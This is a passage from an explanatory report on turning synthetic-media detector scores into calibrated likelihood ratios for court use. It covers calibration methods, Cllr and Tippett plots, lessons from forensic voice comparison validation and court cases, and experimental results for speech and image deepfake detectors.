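Kernel density estimation avoids assuming one overall shape for the scores. The software places a small bell curve on each synthetic score in the calibration set and averages the curves, does the same for the authentic scores, and divides the first average by the second to get the LR. The examiner has to choose the width of the curves. If they are too narrow, small changes in the score change the LR sharply, and if they are too wide, the LR stays near 1 almost everywhere. The LR does not always rise with the score. In one of Morrison's simulations, it rose until just past the highest same-source score in the calibration data and then dropped steeply.

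The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (PAV) assumes only that higher scores should not get lower LRs. It sorts the files by score, writes 1 for synthetic and 0 for authentic, and averages neighbours wherever the sequence goes down. Seven files might give

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1

The fourth and fifth values are in the wrong order, so PAV replaces both with 0.5. The third value, 1, is now too high, and pooling all three gives

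0, 0, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 1, 1

The middle group contains two of the four synthetic files and one of the three authentic ones, so its LR is (2/4) / (1/3) = 1.5. The top two files get an infinite LR and the bottom two an LR of zero, based on only seven files. Larger sets have the same problem at both ends, although adding a fictitious file or two keeps the values finite. In between, the LR stays constant over a wide range of scores and then jumps. PAV follows its calibration data so closely that specialists mostly use it to evaluate other methods.

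Morrison (2024) proposes a compromise. The software first calibrates the scores by one of the usual methods and measures the system's performance. It then finds the pair of perfectly calibrated bell curves with the same performance. Finally, it stretches or compresses the scores, without changing their order, until their overall distribution matches those curves. In Morrison's tests, this gave better calibration than logistic regression.

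### How close do these methods come to the true value?

Morrison tested the methods on the simulated population described earlier, in which the true LRs are known. The task was to decide whether a measurement came from a particular suspect or from someone else in the population. Morrison drew 100 samples, each with 100 sources and 30 measurements per source. Each sample yielded 3,000 same-source scores and 148,500 different-source scores for calibration.

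| Method | Median error (base-10 logarithm) | Error as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct model of the measurements | 0.050 | 1.12 |
| PAV | 0.072 | 1.18 |
| Kernel density | 0.088 | 1.22 |
| Logistic regression | 0.124 | 1.33 |
| Two bell curves, same spread | 0.281 | 1.91 |
| Two bell curves, separate spreads | 0.552 | 3.56 |

The two-curve formula did badly because the different-source scores had a long tail of very low values. The tail inflated the spread shared by the two curves, so the formula returned LRs close to 1 for everything. Logistic regression used the same scores and was much less affected. Anyone using the two-curve formula on a detector should therefore plot the scores first. Morrison also tried scores that measure how similar two items are but ignore how common their properties are, and these gave errors of about 0.2.

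The ranking depends on having plenty of data. Morrison cites simulations by Ali in which logistic regression was the most accurate method when there were only 20 same-source scores. The test also covered only weak evidence, because the true LRs under the distributions Morrison specified ranged from about 0.3 to 3.7. The table therefore doesn't show how the methods would perform at an LR of 1,000.

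### Why examiners cap likelihood ratios

All of these methods can produce LRs more extreme than the data support. In 2016 Vergeer and four colleagues proposed limiting LRs with empirical lower and upper bounds (ELUB). Any LR beyond a bound is replaced with that bound. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's `lir.algorithms.bayeserror` module provides code for this.

The upper bound comes from imagining one more mistake. Take a decision-maker who treats a file as synthetic only if its LR exceeds some value t above 1. By the decision rule given earlier, false positives then weigh t times as heavily as misses, once the prior odds are included. Someone with a useless system that always reports 1 would never call a file synthetic, and would miss them all, at a cost of 1. The real system is worth using at t only if

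m + t × (k + 1) / (N + 1) < 1

Here m is the share of synthetic test files with LRs of t or less, N is the number of authentic test files, and k is the number of those authentic files with LRs above t. The extra 1 counts the imagined mistake, an authentic file to which the system wrongly gave an LR just above t. The upper bound is the highest t that passes.

Suppose 30% of synthetic files get LRs above the bound and no authentic file does. The bound is then about 30 with 100 authentic test files and about 300 with 1,000. If the groups overlap, the bound grows more slowly. For the bell curves in the example, it would be roughly 20 with 100 authentic files, 70 with 1,000 and 200 with 10,000. The score of 11 would get one of these values instead of its LR of 22,000. The lower bound works the same way with the groups reversed, and depends mainly on the number of synthetic test files.

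As a rougher rule, *Calculating LRs for presence of body fluids from mRNA assay data* (2022) puts the highest supportable LR at about the number of independent data points under the alternative hypothesis, here the authentic files. A set of 1,000 clips from 20 speakers has fewer than 1,000 independent data points. The paper also recommends reporting only the LR's order of magnitude.

ELUB is less cautious than it may seem. In the case with 100 authentic files and no overlap, PCAST's upper limit on the false positive rate supports a ratio of only 10, a third of the ELUB bound. A cap also doesn't correct errors inside the bounds or account for a new generator missing from the test files. Morrison and Poh worry instead that ELUB is too conservative and creates its own cliff edge, because a score far beyond the bound gets no more weight than one just at it. They suggest flattening the whole line,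 as in their version of logistic regression. For a detector with a small test set, a hard cap has the advantage that a court can understand where it came from.

### Scoring the likelihood ratios

The log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) measures how good a set of LRs is when the true origin of each file is known. Van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, give the formula, which for detectors becomes

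Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over synthetic files + average of log₂(1 + LR) over authentic files]

The penalty for an authentic file with an LR of 1 is log₂(2) = 1. With an LR of 1/1,000 the penalty is almost zero, and with an LR of 1,000 it is log₂(1,001), or about 10. Each further tenfold increase in the LR adds about 3.3. Suppose a detector gives 10 out of 100 authentic files an LR of 1,000 and the other 90 an LR of 1/1,000. It is right nine times out of ten, but its average penalty on authentic files is about 1, no better than that of a tool that always reports an LR of 1. Capping the LR limits the penalty, which is about 6 for an authentic file with an LR of 70.

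Cllr is the sum of a discrimination loss and a calibration loss. To separate them, the analyst applies PAV to the test results, using the known answers. This gives the best LRs obtainable without changing the order of the files. The Cllr of these LRs is the discrimination loss, and the rest of the original Cllr is the calibration loss.

The bell-curve example has a Cllr of 0.52. Nearly all of that is discrimination loss, because the curves overlap and the calibration is right. If the vendor doubled every LLR, the Cllr would rise to about 0.62, and the extra 0.10 would be calibration loss. If the vendor multiplied every LLR by four, the Cllr would rise to about 1.03, and users would be better off ignoring the detector. The equal error rate would be 16% in all three cases.

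There is no agreed value for a good Cllr. Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on automated LR systems and found that 80 reported Cllr, with values for speaker recognition ranging from 0.0002 to 0.98. Much of that variation probably comes from the test sets, so comparing the Cllr of two detectors is of little use unless both were tested on the same files. Cllr also gives equal weight to misleading evidence in either direction, which a court may not want. The calibration loss can't be used to tell whether the LRs are too strong or too weak.

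### Reading a Tippett plot

A Tippett plot shows the whole range of results that Cllr condenses into one number. The horizontal axis is the LR, on a logarithmic scale. One curve gives the share of synthetic files with at least that LR, and the other gives the share of authentic files. For the bell-curve example, three points on the curves are:

| LR of at least | Synthetic files | Authentic files |
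|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 99.4% | 69% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 20 | 31% | 0.6% |

The authentic curve to the right of 1 is the first place to look. Its height at 1 is the share of authentic files with misleading evidence against them, and it reaches zero at the highest LR that any authentic file received in the test. The synthetic curve to the left of 1 shows misleading evidence in the other direction. Some authors draw one of the curves as the share of files with at most a given LR, instead of at least that LR, so the labels are worth checking.

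The plot also allows a rough test of calibration. In a well-calibrated system, no more than 1 authentic file in 20 can have an LR of 20 or more, and no more than 1 in 1,000 can have an LR of 1,000 or more. In the example, 0.6% of authentic files have an LR of at least 20, well below the 5% limit. If the vendor multiplied every LLR by four, that share would rise to 8.5% and the system would fail. Doubling the LLRs would give 4%, so a system can pass this test even when its LRs are too extreme. A PAV plot, which compares the reported LRs with the best obtainable ones, is more sensitive.

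### Combining several detectors

Adding the LLRs of two detectors is correct only if a high score from one does not make a high score from the other more likely, among authentic files and among synthetic files considered separately. This is the independence assumption mentioned earlier, and we can calculate the error that results from violating it.

Independence fails completely when the second detector is a copy of the first. If each reports an LR of 20, multiplying gives 400, but the second result adds nothing and the correct LR is still 20. Partial overlap is more common. Suppose two detectors behave like the one in the example and, within each class, their scores have a correlation of 0.8, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means they move exactly in step. For bell curves like these, the correct combined LLR is the sum divided by 1 plus the correlation. If both detectors report an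 LLR of 3, the sum is 6, which gives an LR of about 400. The correct LLR is 6 / 1.8 = 3.3, which gives an LR of about 28. Multiplying the two LRs therefore overstates the evidence by a factor of 14, even though each is correct on its own.

Negroni and colleagues try to make the results of their five speech detectors independent by training each detector on genuine speech with only one kind of flaw added, such as unnatural pitch, over-smoothed sound or uneven loudness. Two detectors are then less likely to respond to the same thing. But some flaws arise together. They report that the older method of joining recorded snippets of speech can disturb both pitch and loudness, so the pitch and loudness detectors' results are unlikely to be independent for recordings made that way.

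A safer method is to let the data set the weights. Logistic regression can take several scores at once and fit

LLR = α + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂

to files that both detectors have examined. If two detectors largely repeat each other, the fitted weights shrink. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, each LLR would get a weight of about 0.56 instead of 1. The weights hold only for files like those in the calibration set, because two detectors that disagree about familiar generators may both be fooled by a new one.

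Video frames raise the same problem on a larger scale. A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second has 300 frames, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If each frame has an LLR of 0.1, which is hardly any evidence, the LLRs add up to 30, an LR of about ten trillion. Morrison's suggestion for repeated measurements within a voice recording would work here too. The examiner would average the frame results, treat the average as a new score for the whole clip, and calibrate it on other whole clips.

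## What does forensic voice comparison teach about validation?

A calibrated detector gives reliable likelihood ratios (LRs) only for files like those in its calibration set. Before anyone relies on its LR for a disputed file, someone has to validate the detector by testing it on files of known origin that resemble the disputed one. Specialists in forensic voice comparison have argued about how to do this since the 1960s. They assess whether two recordings contain the same person's voice, usually comparing a questioned recording, such as a threatening phone call, with a recording of a known suspect.

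### From voiceprints to likelihood ratios

The earliest method used spectrograms, which are pictures of the energy in a sound at each frequency and moment. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* traces it to two researchers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, who wrote a classified report in 1944 on identifying the speakers in intercepted enemy radio messages (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They warned that a person's speech changes with the microphone, the situation, emotion and disguise. They also suggested finding out how common each feature of speech was in the relevant population, because similarity in a common feature is weak evidence. No known record shows that anyone tested the method.

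Lawrence Kersta, also at Bell, revived the idea in 1962 in a much simpler form. The examiner put spectrograms of the same ten common words side by side and judged by eye whether they matched. Kersta reported 99.65% correct identifications, but the true speaker was always among the candidates, and the words were spoken in isolation and recorded on about the same date.

Error rates were very different under other conditions. At Michigan State University, 29 examiners made 34,996 comparisons. When conditions approximated casework and the examiners had to decide every time, the false identification rate was about 6% and the false elimination rate about 13%. The researchers estimated that these rates would have fallen to 2% and 5% if the examiners could have declined to give an opinion, which they would have done in about a quarter of comparisons. FBI examiners later reported rates of 0.31% and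 0.53%, but they reached a decision in only 34.8% of their 2,000 comparisons.

In 1979 the US National Research Council concluded that spectrogram comparison relied on assumptions about how voices vary that neither theory nor representative data adequately supported, and it urged great caution. *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony* (Morrison and Thompson, 2017) reports that the FBI then stopped using spectrograms in court but kept using them in investigations until 2011.

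From around 2000, a growing number of specialists reported LRs instead. In an automatic system, software measures the frequency content of each recording about 100 times a second, gives the pair of recordings a score, and converts the score into an LR. An LR suits the evidence better than a declared match, because one person's recordings differ and different people's recordings can be alike. An LR from an automatic system is also easier to check than a spectrogram examiner's conclusion, which is a personal judgment throughout. The system's users make their personal judgments at the start, when they choose the data and model, and another expert can repeat the rest.

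The change is far from complete. Yang and colleagues cite an INTERPOL survey with 91 responses from 69 countries, in which methods based on spectrograms were still the most common among respondents in Africa, Asia, the Middle East, and South and Central America.

### What the 2021 consensus asks for

*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) recommends what an expert should do before giving a court a likelihood ratio (LR) from a voice comparison system. Thirteen specialists agreed on the recommendations, and seven more supported them. The paper does not present them as a formal standard.

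The expert first tells the court which two hypotheses the LR compares, including the relevant population, and describes the conditions of the two recordings. These include background noise, compression, distance from the microphone, speaking style, the amount of speech and the time between the recordings.

The expert then collects test pairs that reproduce those conditions. If the questioned recording is a noisy mobile call and the suspect's recording is a quiet police interview, each test pair consists of a noisy mobile call and a quiet interview. Some pairs come from one speaker and others from two. The system computes an LR for each pair without information about which kind it is. Because the test uses these final LRs, it covers every stage of the system, including calibration.

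No speaker in the test pairs should also appear in the training or calibration data, because even a different recording of the same person would make the results look too good. If recordings are scarce, the expert can use cross-validation. To calibrate the score for a comparison of speakers A and B, the software leaves out every score that involves A or B and fits the conversion to the rest, repeating this for each pair.

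The expert must judge subjectively whether the data resemble the case closely enough. Morrison and colleagues want the expert to tell the court that this judgment is subjective and to describe the data well enough for another expert to challenge the choice. They argue that this judgment leaves less room for bias than a subjective conclusion would, because it comes at an early stage. An expert may reuse an earlier validation report if its population and conditions are similar enough to those of the case. If no such report exists and the expert cannot obtain suitable data, the expert should not compare the recordings.

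The validation report should contain the log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) and a Tippett plot. A Cllr above 1 shows that the system is badly calibrated. A lower value does not prove that the system is well calibrated, so the expert also checks whether the curves in the Tippett plot are shifted to one side or stretched. If the system is badly calibrated, the expert should again stop.

Morrison and colleagues accept any Cllr below 1 for a well-calibrated system, reasoning that weak evidence is still evidence. Five independent findings with an LR of 3 each have a combined LR of 243, so a court that dismissed each one as too weak would lose a lot of information.

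This threshold does little to detect exaggerated LRs. As the bell-curve example showed, a vendor can double every log-likelihood ratio, which turns an LR of 100 into 10,000, and still get a Cllr well below 1. Experts could reduce this risk by reporting the calibration loss separately.

The last check is whether the LR in the case falls inside the range of LRs from the test, or just outside it. If the test LRs ranged from 1/1,000 to 100 and the case LR is 10,000, Morrison and colleagues would suspect a mistake, such as test data that do not match the case.

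### Ten systems on the same recordings

A joint test called forensic_eval_01 shows how much systems can differ under the same casework conditions. The organisers gave participants a set of training recordings and a set of test recordings that reflected a real case, and asked them to test their existing systems. The participants, many of them from working forensic laboratories, published results for ten systems between 2016 and 2019. Morrison and Enzinger (2019), in *Multi-laboratory evaluation of forensic voice comparison systems*, list the best version of each. Six of the ten were:

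| System | Cllr | Discrimination loss | Calibration loss | EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batvox 3.1 | 0.593 | 0.396 | 0.198 | 12.6% |
| Batvox 4.1 | 0.365 | 0.317 | 0.048 | 9.6% |
| VOCALISE 2017B | 0.267 | 0.239 | 0.029 | 7.0% |
| Nuance 11.1 | 0.255 | 0.124 | 0.130 | 3.1% |
| VOCALISE 2019A | 0.246 | 0.189 | 0.057 | 5.3% |
| Phonexia BETA4 | 0.208 | 0.098 | 0.110 | 2.2% |

Newer technology generally did better, but good discrimination did not guarantee good calibration. Nuance 11.1 had a much lower equal error rate (EER) than VOCALISE 2019A but a slightly higher Cllr, because half of its Cllr was calibration loss. In Batvox 3.1 and the Phonexia systems, the commercial software's own score adjustments caused the miscalibration.

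Systems that used recordings matching the case also outperformed systems trained only on other material, and using more of these recordings gave better results. Except with the oldest technology, the best approach was to train the system on a large general collection and then adjust it with recordings like those in the case.

These figures are probably a little optimistic, since Morrison and Enzinger picked the best version of each system after seeing the test results. They also warn that the systems' ranking might change in another case. But the figures are more useful to a court than results on public benchmarks. Yang and colleagues cite a speaker recognition system with an EER of 0.39% on a popular benchmark, which is less than a fifth of the best EER in the table. They caution against treating such a figure as the error rate in a case.

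### How much testing is enough?

*The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024) considers how validation results should affect the person who weighs the evidence. In its example, Alice hears that an expert, Bert, has identified the source of some evidence. Knowing nothing about Bert's record, she gives his opinion a likelihood ratio (LR) of 4. After seeing how often he was right in tests with known answers, she raises it to 358. The size of the change depends on the number of tests, and each additional test adds less than the one before.

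The same reasoning applies to the detector that labels 90% of synthetic files and 5% of authentic files "synthetic". Suppose a judge initially considers every value of each rate equally likely. After a test on 20 files of each kind, with 18 correct detections and 1 false positive, the judge's LR for the label should be (18 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 9.5. With the same error rates, it would be about 16.5 after a test on 200 files of each kind and about 17.8 after a test on 2,000. Beyond a few hundred files, their similarity to the case matters much more than their number.

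Finding files that resemble the case takes a lot of work. Barlow and colleagues, who compare writing styles to identify authors, write that for each case an expert has to decide how much data to use, convert texts from different sources to the same format, partly by hand, and choose whether the different-author pairs should include the authors in the case. Little research shows which choice is best, so the expert has to test it and justify it in the report. In forensic_eval_01, many participants had trouble finding the time even though the organisers supplied the recordings, and half of the papers arrived at the end of the roughly two-year submission period.

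Specialists also disagree about whether everyone must validate in the same way. Many experts listen to the recordings, measure features such as vowel frequencies, and then reach a conclusion by judgment. Kirchhuebel, Brown and Foulkes (2023), in *What does method validation look like for forensic voice comparison*, propose validating this work mainly by testing the expert's competence. After Morrison criticised the proposal, *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023) objected that there is more than one acceptable way to demonstrate validity. This is a reasonable objection to requiring a single set of metrics, but a test of competence still needs cases with known answers under realistic conditions. Morrison led the consensus, co-organised forensic_eval_01 and runs a forensic consultancy, so much of the case for numerical validation comes from one person and close collaborators.

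Other researchers are trying to make the LR easier to examine. Ben-Amor, Bonastre and van der Vloed (2024), in *Forensic speaker recognition with BA-LR*, describe each recording by the presence or absence of a set of voice attributes and calculate an overall LR from the attributes' LRs. They calibrated and tested the method on a forensically realistic database. An opposing expert could then question a particular attribute, which is hard to do when a neural network gives only a single score.

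At least one study of cloned voices uses stricter thresholds than the consensus. *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls a Cllr below 0.4 good and one above 0.6 weak, based on values typical in other work. Such labels may help researchers compare methods, but they are a poor reason to exclude evidence. A well-calibrated system with a Cllr of 0.7 usually produces weak evidence, but its LRs correctly show a court how weak that evidence is. The same system would be of little use to a platform that needs an LR of 99 before it acts, because few files would reach that value.

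### What happened in court

US courts disagreed about voiceprints for decades. In *People v. King* (1968), Kersta claimed accuracy comparable to that of fingerprints. Seven scientific and technical witnesses disputed this, Kersta admitted that his conclusion was entirely subjective, and the appeal court rejected the evidence. A federal appeals court also rejected voiceprints in *United States v. Addison* (1974), because scientists did not generally accept them. But Maine's highest court admitted them in *State v. Williams* (1978) and treated doubts about the examiner's judgment and the test conditions as affecting only how much weight the evidence deserved. Morrison and Thompson cite a count of published rulings from 1967 to 1999 in which 22 courts admitted voice comparison evidence and 15 excluded it.

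In *United States v. Angleton* (2003), the judge excluded the defence's spectrogram evidence, finding that its error rates are "unknown and vary widely depending on the conditions" of the analysis. By 2017, Morrison and Thompson knew of no later reported case in which such evidence had survived a challenge under *Daubert*, the US Supreme Court's test for scientific testimony.

In *United States v. Ahmed* (2015), a terrorism prosecution in New York, an expert used an automatic system, Batvox 4.1, to compare recordings of a defendant, who spoke Swedish, Somali and Arabic, with a video of a man whose mouth was covered and with two poor-quality mobile calls. The expert defined the relevant population as young male Somali and Swedish speakers from the Stockholm area. But the roughly 11,000 recordings given to Batvox for comparison included only 10 to 20 Somali-Swedish speakers. Batvox chose 45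 of these recordings, so most probably came from speakers without a Somali accent. An accent that the defendant shared with many other people could therefore count as evidence of identity.

The expert then greatly overstated the software's result. For the video, Batvox first gave an LR of 35, which rose to 158 after the expert added recordings to compensate for the difference in recording conditions. The expert called the second result "extremely strong support", which meant an LR of at least a million on the expert's own scale. The final conclusion combined this result with listening and acoustic measurements in what the expert called a holistic judgment.

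Nobody had tested that procedure as a whole. Under cross-examination, the expert, who had worked on 350 to 400 cases, could not point to the results of any blind test. The prosecution argued that Batvox had ranked near the top in a 2012 evaluation by NIST, but Batvox's maker had entered a research system, not the product the expert used, and the test recordings were unlike those in the case. Morrison and Thompson think the judge should have excluded the testimony. The judge never ruled, because the case ended in a plea bargain soon after the hearing.

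In *R v O'Doherty* (2002), the Northern Ireland Court of Appeal held that, with a few exceptions, prosecutors should not rely on an expert who has listened to the recordings but made no acoustic measurements. In Australia, a trial over a $150 million telephone fraud included voice comparison based on likelihood ratios.

A court may also decide that it needs no expert. In *United States v. Arce-Lopez* (2013), a federal court in Puerto Rico excluded voice comparison testimony because it thought jurors could compare the voices themselves. Lab Manager reports that a later study tested this assumption on recordings like those in an actual case, and an automatic system outperformed the listeners. Jurors would probably be no better at spotting clones. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 529 listeners correctly classified speech as genuine or cloned 73% of the time, compared with about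 50% for guessing.

### What carries over to synthetic media

The practice of testing under the conditions of the case applies well to detectors of synthetic media. If a disputed voice message went through a messaging app, the authentic and synthetic test clips should go through the same app. A study of cloned voices by Yang, Sun and colleagues shows why both kinds of clip need the same treatment. They measured the vowel in "foot" in two sets of genuine recordings of one speaker, from different sessions. A statistical model separated the sessions with an equal error rate (EER) of 16.8%, although all the speech was real. The same kind of model separated the speaker's genuine voice from clones with an EER of 5.8%. If a detector's authentic and synthetic test clips come from different microphones or different years, some of its apparent success may come from those differences.

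Detectors should also be calibrated and tested on separate data, but separating the speakers is not enough. If clips from one generator appear in both sets, the detector may do well because it has learned that generator's characteristics. A fairer test would leave out all clips from one generator, train and calibrate on the others, test on the clips left out, and repeat this for each generator. The consensus recommends the same procedure for speakers when data are scarce.

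Vendors could publish Cllr values and Tippett plots as easily as voice comparison experts do. They would have to state the exact version of the detector they tested, since the prosecution in *Ahmed* relied on a test of different software. Morrison and Thompson recommend that experts make no changes to a system once testing begins. A customer who uses a detector over the internet may be unable to ensure this, because the vendor can update the software between the test and the case.

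### Where the analogy fails

Voices change slowly. Yang and colleagues describe how the vowels in Queen Elizabeth II's Christmas broadcasts shifted between the 1950s and the early 1970s, then changed little through the 1980s. A validation report on speakers from a particular region can therefore remain useful for years, although the software it covers may become outdated sooner. New generators of synthetic media appear within months, so a detector's miss rate may be out of date by the time a case reaches court. Its false positive rate should stay accurate longer, unless phones and apps start processing authentic recordings in new ways.

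Generators are also much harder to sample than speakers. An expert can recruit 100 people from a population and expect the next person to resemble at least some of them. A detector's test set might contain thousands of clips but only five generators. Suppose the detector works on all five, none of which was in its training data. Even if the five were a random sample of the generators in use, the detector could fail on up to 45% of generators, at the 95% confidence level. With 20 generators the limit would be 14%, and lowering it to 5% would require 59. In practice the sample is not random, because researchers test the generators they know about and can access.

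Forgers can also adapt to the detector. Speakers can disguise their voices by whispering or changing their pitch, but anatomy and habit limit them, and an expert can record volunteers trying the same disguises. A forger with access to the detector can keep generating clips until one passes. If the detector misses 10% of clips and the attempts are independent, a forger who makes 20 clips has an 88% chance of getting at least one labelled "authentic". Among clips from forgers who do this, that label would have an LR of 0.88 / 0.95, or about 0.93, which is almost no evidence. A validation test on ordinary clips would still give the earlier figure of about 0.105.

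Even careful validation on human speakers doesn't show that a voice comparison system can tell a suspect from a clone of the suspect's voice. Suppose a system gives an LR of 500 in favour of the suspect over another speaker, and a good clone of the suspect would be just as likely to get that score. The LR for the suspect over a clone is then 1, so the score doesn't help determine whether the suspect or a generator produced the words. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend considering artificial generation as a separate explanation. If the dispute is about one known person, an examiner can collect genuine recordings of that person, clone the voice with several generators and test the detector on the recordings and the clones.

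Those generators may still not include the one the forger used. Under a strict reading of the consensus, an examiner who cannot find representative test data should stop, which would rule out an LR whenever the generator is unknown. That rule seems too strict for a finding of "synthetic" if the detector rarely flags authentic files under the conditions of the case. The rule seems right for a finding of "authentic", unless the examiner limits the hypothesis to the generators in the test. The examiner could then report that the findings favour a genuine recording over a clone from any of six named generators, and offer no LR for other generators.

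## How well have likelihood ratios for synthetic media worked in experiments?

Only a few published studies have converted the output of a detector of synthetic media into likelihood ratios (LRs) and measured how good they were. By 2011, forensic scientists were already calculating LRs for a related question, whether a particular camera took a photograph. Small manufacturing flaws in a camera's sensor leave a faint noise pattern in its pictures, which an examiner can compare with reference pictures from the same camera. CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, describes a later study that covered 48 cameras. The practice spread slowly. Ferrara, Haraksim and Beslay (2021) note in *Performance Evaluation of Source Camera Attribution by Using Likelihood Ratio Methods* that evaluations typically stop at similarity scores, which are hard to interpret.

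### Speech from any speaker

Negroni and colleagues' five-detector system is the easiest to inspect. Besides the pitch, smoothing and loudness detectors mentioned earlier, it has one for spurious narrow tones and one for damaged phase (the relative timing of the waves that make up a sound). The researchers trained all five on genuine speech with added flaws rather than on fakes, then tested each on synthetic speech expected to contain the flaw it detects. The equal error rate (EER) was between 6% and 7% for phase and smoothing, 23% each for loudness and tones, and 29% for pitch.

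The choice of calibration files mattered much more than the formula. When Negroni and colleagues calibrated each detector on fakes with its own flaw and added up the log-likelihood ratios (LLRs), the log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr) was above 1, so users would have done better to ignore the result. It fell below 1 only when all five detectors shared a calibration set with three kinds of synthetic speech. This is probably because calibrating on separate sets tests the wrong hypothesis. If a loudness detector is calibrated only on fakes with irregular loudness, its LLR will count normal loudness as good evidence of a genuine recording, although many fakes have other flaws instead. With the shared set, the formula based on two bell curves did slightly better than kernel density estimation, and 50 fakes of each kind were enough.

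The best version, which summed the five LLRs, had an EER of 19.8% and a Cllr of 0.638 on ASVspoof 2019. Using only the strongest of the five gave a Cllr of 0.855, and using learned weights gave 0.907. If the scores formed two bell curves with the same spread, a perfectly calibrated system with this EER would have a Cllr of about 0.61. The LRs were therefore about as strong as they should have been, and the main weakness was discrimination. The result is probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the best of 40 combinations of formula, calibration set and set size after seeing how each did on the test files. Three of the ten speech synthesis systems in the test had also supplied calibration files.

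Negroni and colleagues then ran the calibrated detectors on two newer collections, ASVspoof 5 and SpoofCeleb, the second of which contains speech recorded in everyday conditions. They report each detector's average LLR, and adding these averages gives the average for the whole system:

| Collection | Synthesis systems | Average LLR, synthetic | Average LLR, authentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 10 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
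| ASVspoof 5 | 15 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| SpoofCeleb | 18 | −0.4 | −1.2 |

The typical synthetic recording in ASVspoof 5 therefore produced no evidence either way. In SpoofCeleb, the LR for the typical synthetic recording favored authenticity by a factor of about 1.5. The researchers call the SpoofCeleb results promising because some detectors still responded to the flaws they were built to detect. That is a fair description of the individual detectors, but a court that received the combined LRs would usually have been better off without them.

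Much of the drop came from the loudness detector. On ASVspoof 2019, its average LLR was 1.04 higher for synthetic recordings than for authentic ones, about half of the whole system's gap. On ASVspoof 5 its gap was only 0.06, apparently because most newer generators no longer have this flaw. The smoothing and phase detectors still had gaps of about 0.3 on ASVspoof 5, but in SpoofCeleb the authentic recordings seemed slightly more over-smoothed than the synthetic ones. The tone detector gave an average LLR of 3, an LR of about 20, for two systems that use a component called WaveGlow, but was of little use for the rest. The pitch detector contributed almost nothing on any collection.

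Negroni and colleagues also built a sixth detector to show how a collection of recordings can mislead. Synthetic recordings in ASVspoof 2019 tend to have shorter and more uniform silences than authentic ones, especially at the beginning and end. Adding a detector that measured only these silences cut the system's EER from about 20% to about 12%. For one synthesis system, it raised the typical LR from about 0.6 to about 6. But trimming the pauses from a genuine voice message could make it look synthetic in the same way. A single large network may rely on silences without anyone noticing, but this system adds separate LLRs, so an examiner can see how much the silences contribute and remove that contribution.

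Large networks discriminate much better. *WeDefense* (Zhang, Rohdin and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit for detecting synthetic speech and tests it on the ASVspoof 5 benchmark. According to *ASVspoof 5*, the main test set contains about 139,000 authentic and 542,000 synthetic recordings. The synthetic recordings come from 16 attacks absent from the training and development data, seven of them designed to fool detectors or voice login systems. The organisers compressed some recordings or simulated a telephone line. For the first time, they encouraged teams to submit log-likelihood ratios (LLRs), but did not require them.

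Zhang and colleagues fitted logistic regression to the development set and then applied it to the test set. Their best detector in this comparison had the following results:

| | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| EER | 1.2% | 8.1% |
| Cllr before calibration | 0.403 | 1.279 |
| Cllr after calibration | 0.076 | 0.564 |

The values "before calibration" were already LLRs, which the researchers had computed by removing the prior of the training data from the network's probabilities. In principle, this should have been enough, but on the test set the values had a higher Cllr than a tool that always reported an LR of 1 would have had. Logistic regression lowered the test-set Cllr a lot, to 0.564, but that was still seven times the Cllr on the files used to fit it. For two bell curves with an EER of 8.1%, perfect calibration would give a Cllr of just under 0.3, so roughly half of the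 0.564 is probably calibration loss.

### Speech from one known person

When a court wants to know whether someone cloned a particular person's voice, the test can be narrower. Yang and colleagues built separate models for each of six speakers, using YouTube interviews for four and clean public recordings for two. They cloned the voices with two commercial generators, ElevenLabs and Parrot AI, and made more than 250 sentences per speaker. Their software compared each measurement's probability under a model of the speaker's real voice with its probability under a model of the clone.

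| Feature | Cllr across the six speakers | EER |
|---|---|---|
| Resonances of the vowel in "foot" | 0.21–0.44 | 4.4–15.1% |
| Resonances of the next-best vowel | 0.40–0.76 | 10.5–27.8% |
| Resonances pooled over all vowels | 0.66–0.94 | 21.1–37.6% |
| General shape of the sound spectrum | 0.76–0.92 | 27.5–36.7% |
| Pitch over the whole recording | 0.86–0.97 | 31.4–42.1% |

The clones reproduced the speakers' overall sound quite well but got individual vowels wrong. Yang and colleagues suspect that generators smooth out regional accents and personal habits. They tested every vowel and report the two that worked best for each speaker, which makes the results look better than they should. But the vowel in "foot" worked best for all six speakers, which is unlikely to be due to chance. It worked less well for the two speakers with clean recordings, perhaps because a generator can make a better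 clone from a clean recording.

Yang and colleagues recommend using the method with about ten minutes of the disputed voice, which is longer than most threatening voicemails, and a similar amount of verified speech from the supposed speaker. Phonexia's commercial detector accepts recordings as short as three seconds. The method's measurements also depend on accurate transcripts, which took the researchers more time than anything else.

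Another problem with the comparison is that the model of the real voice came from the same recording session as the real speech used in the test against clones. A disputed recording will usually come from another day. The researchers' own figures show that a speaker's vowels differ between sessions, so genuine speech from a second session might fit the clone model better than the model of the real voice. An examiner would have to measure how often this happens before using the method in a case. Yang and colleagues write that the method is not a full LR system for court use.

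### Images

*Score-based Likelihood Ratios for Deepfake Image Evidence* (2026), a study of face swaps, reports the lowest Cllr. The software describes each image with 2,048 numbers, measures how similar they are to those of authentic images, and converts the similarity into an LR by kernel density estimation. The EER was 1.92%. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (PAV) then reduced the Cllr from 0.0202 to 0.0128.

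The lower figure, 0.0128, is probably a best case. The test had 156 comparisons of each kind. If the researchers fitted PAV to the test results themselves, and only two authentic and two synthetic images were in the wrong order, the Cllr would be exactly 2/156, or 0.0128. All the other images would get an LR of zero or infinity in the right direction, which adds no penalty. If they did this, 0.0128 is the discrimination loss, and 0.0202 is the better guide to how the system would do on similar new images.

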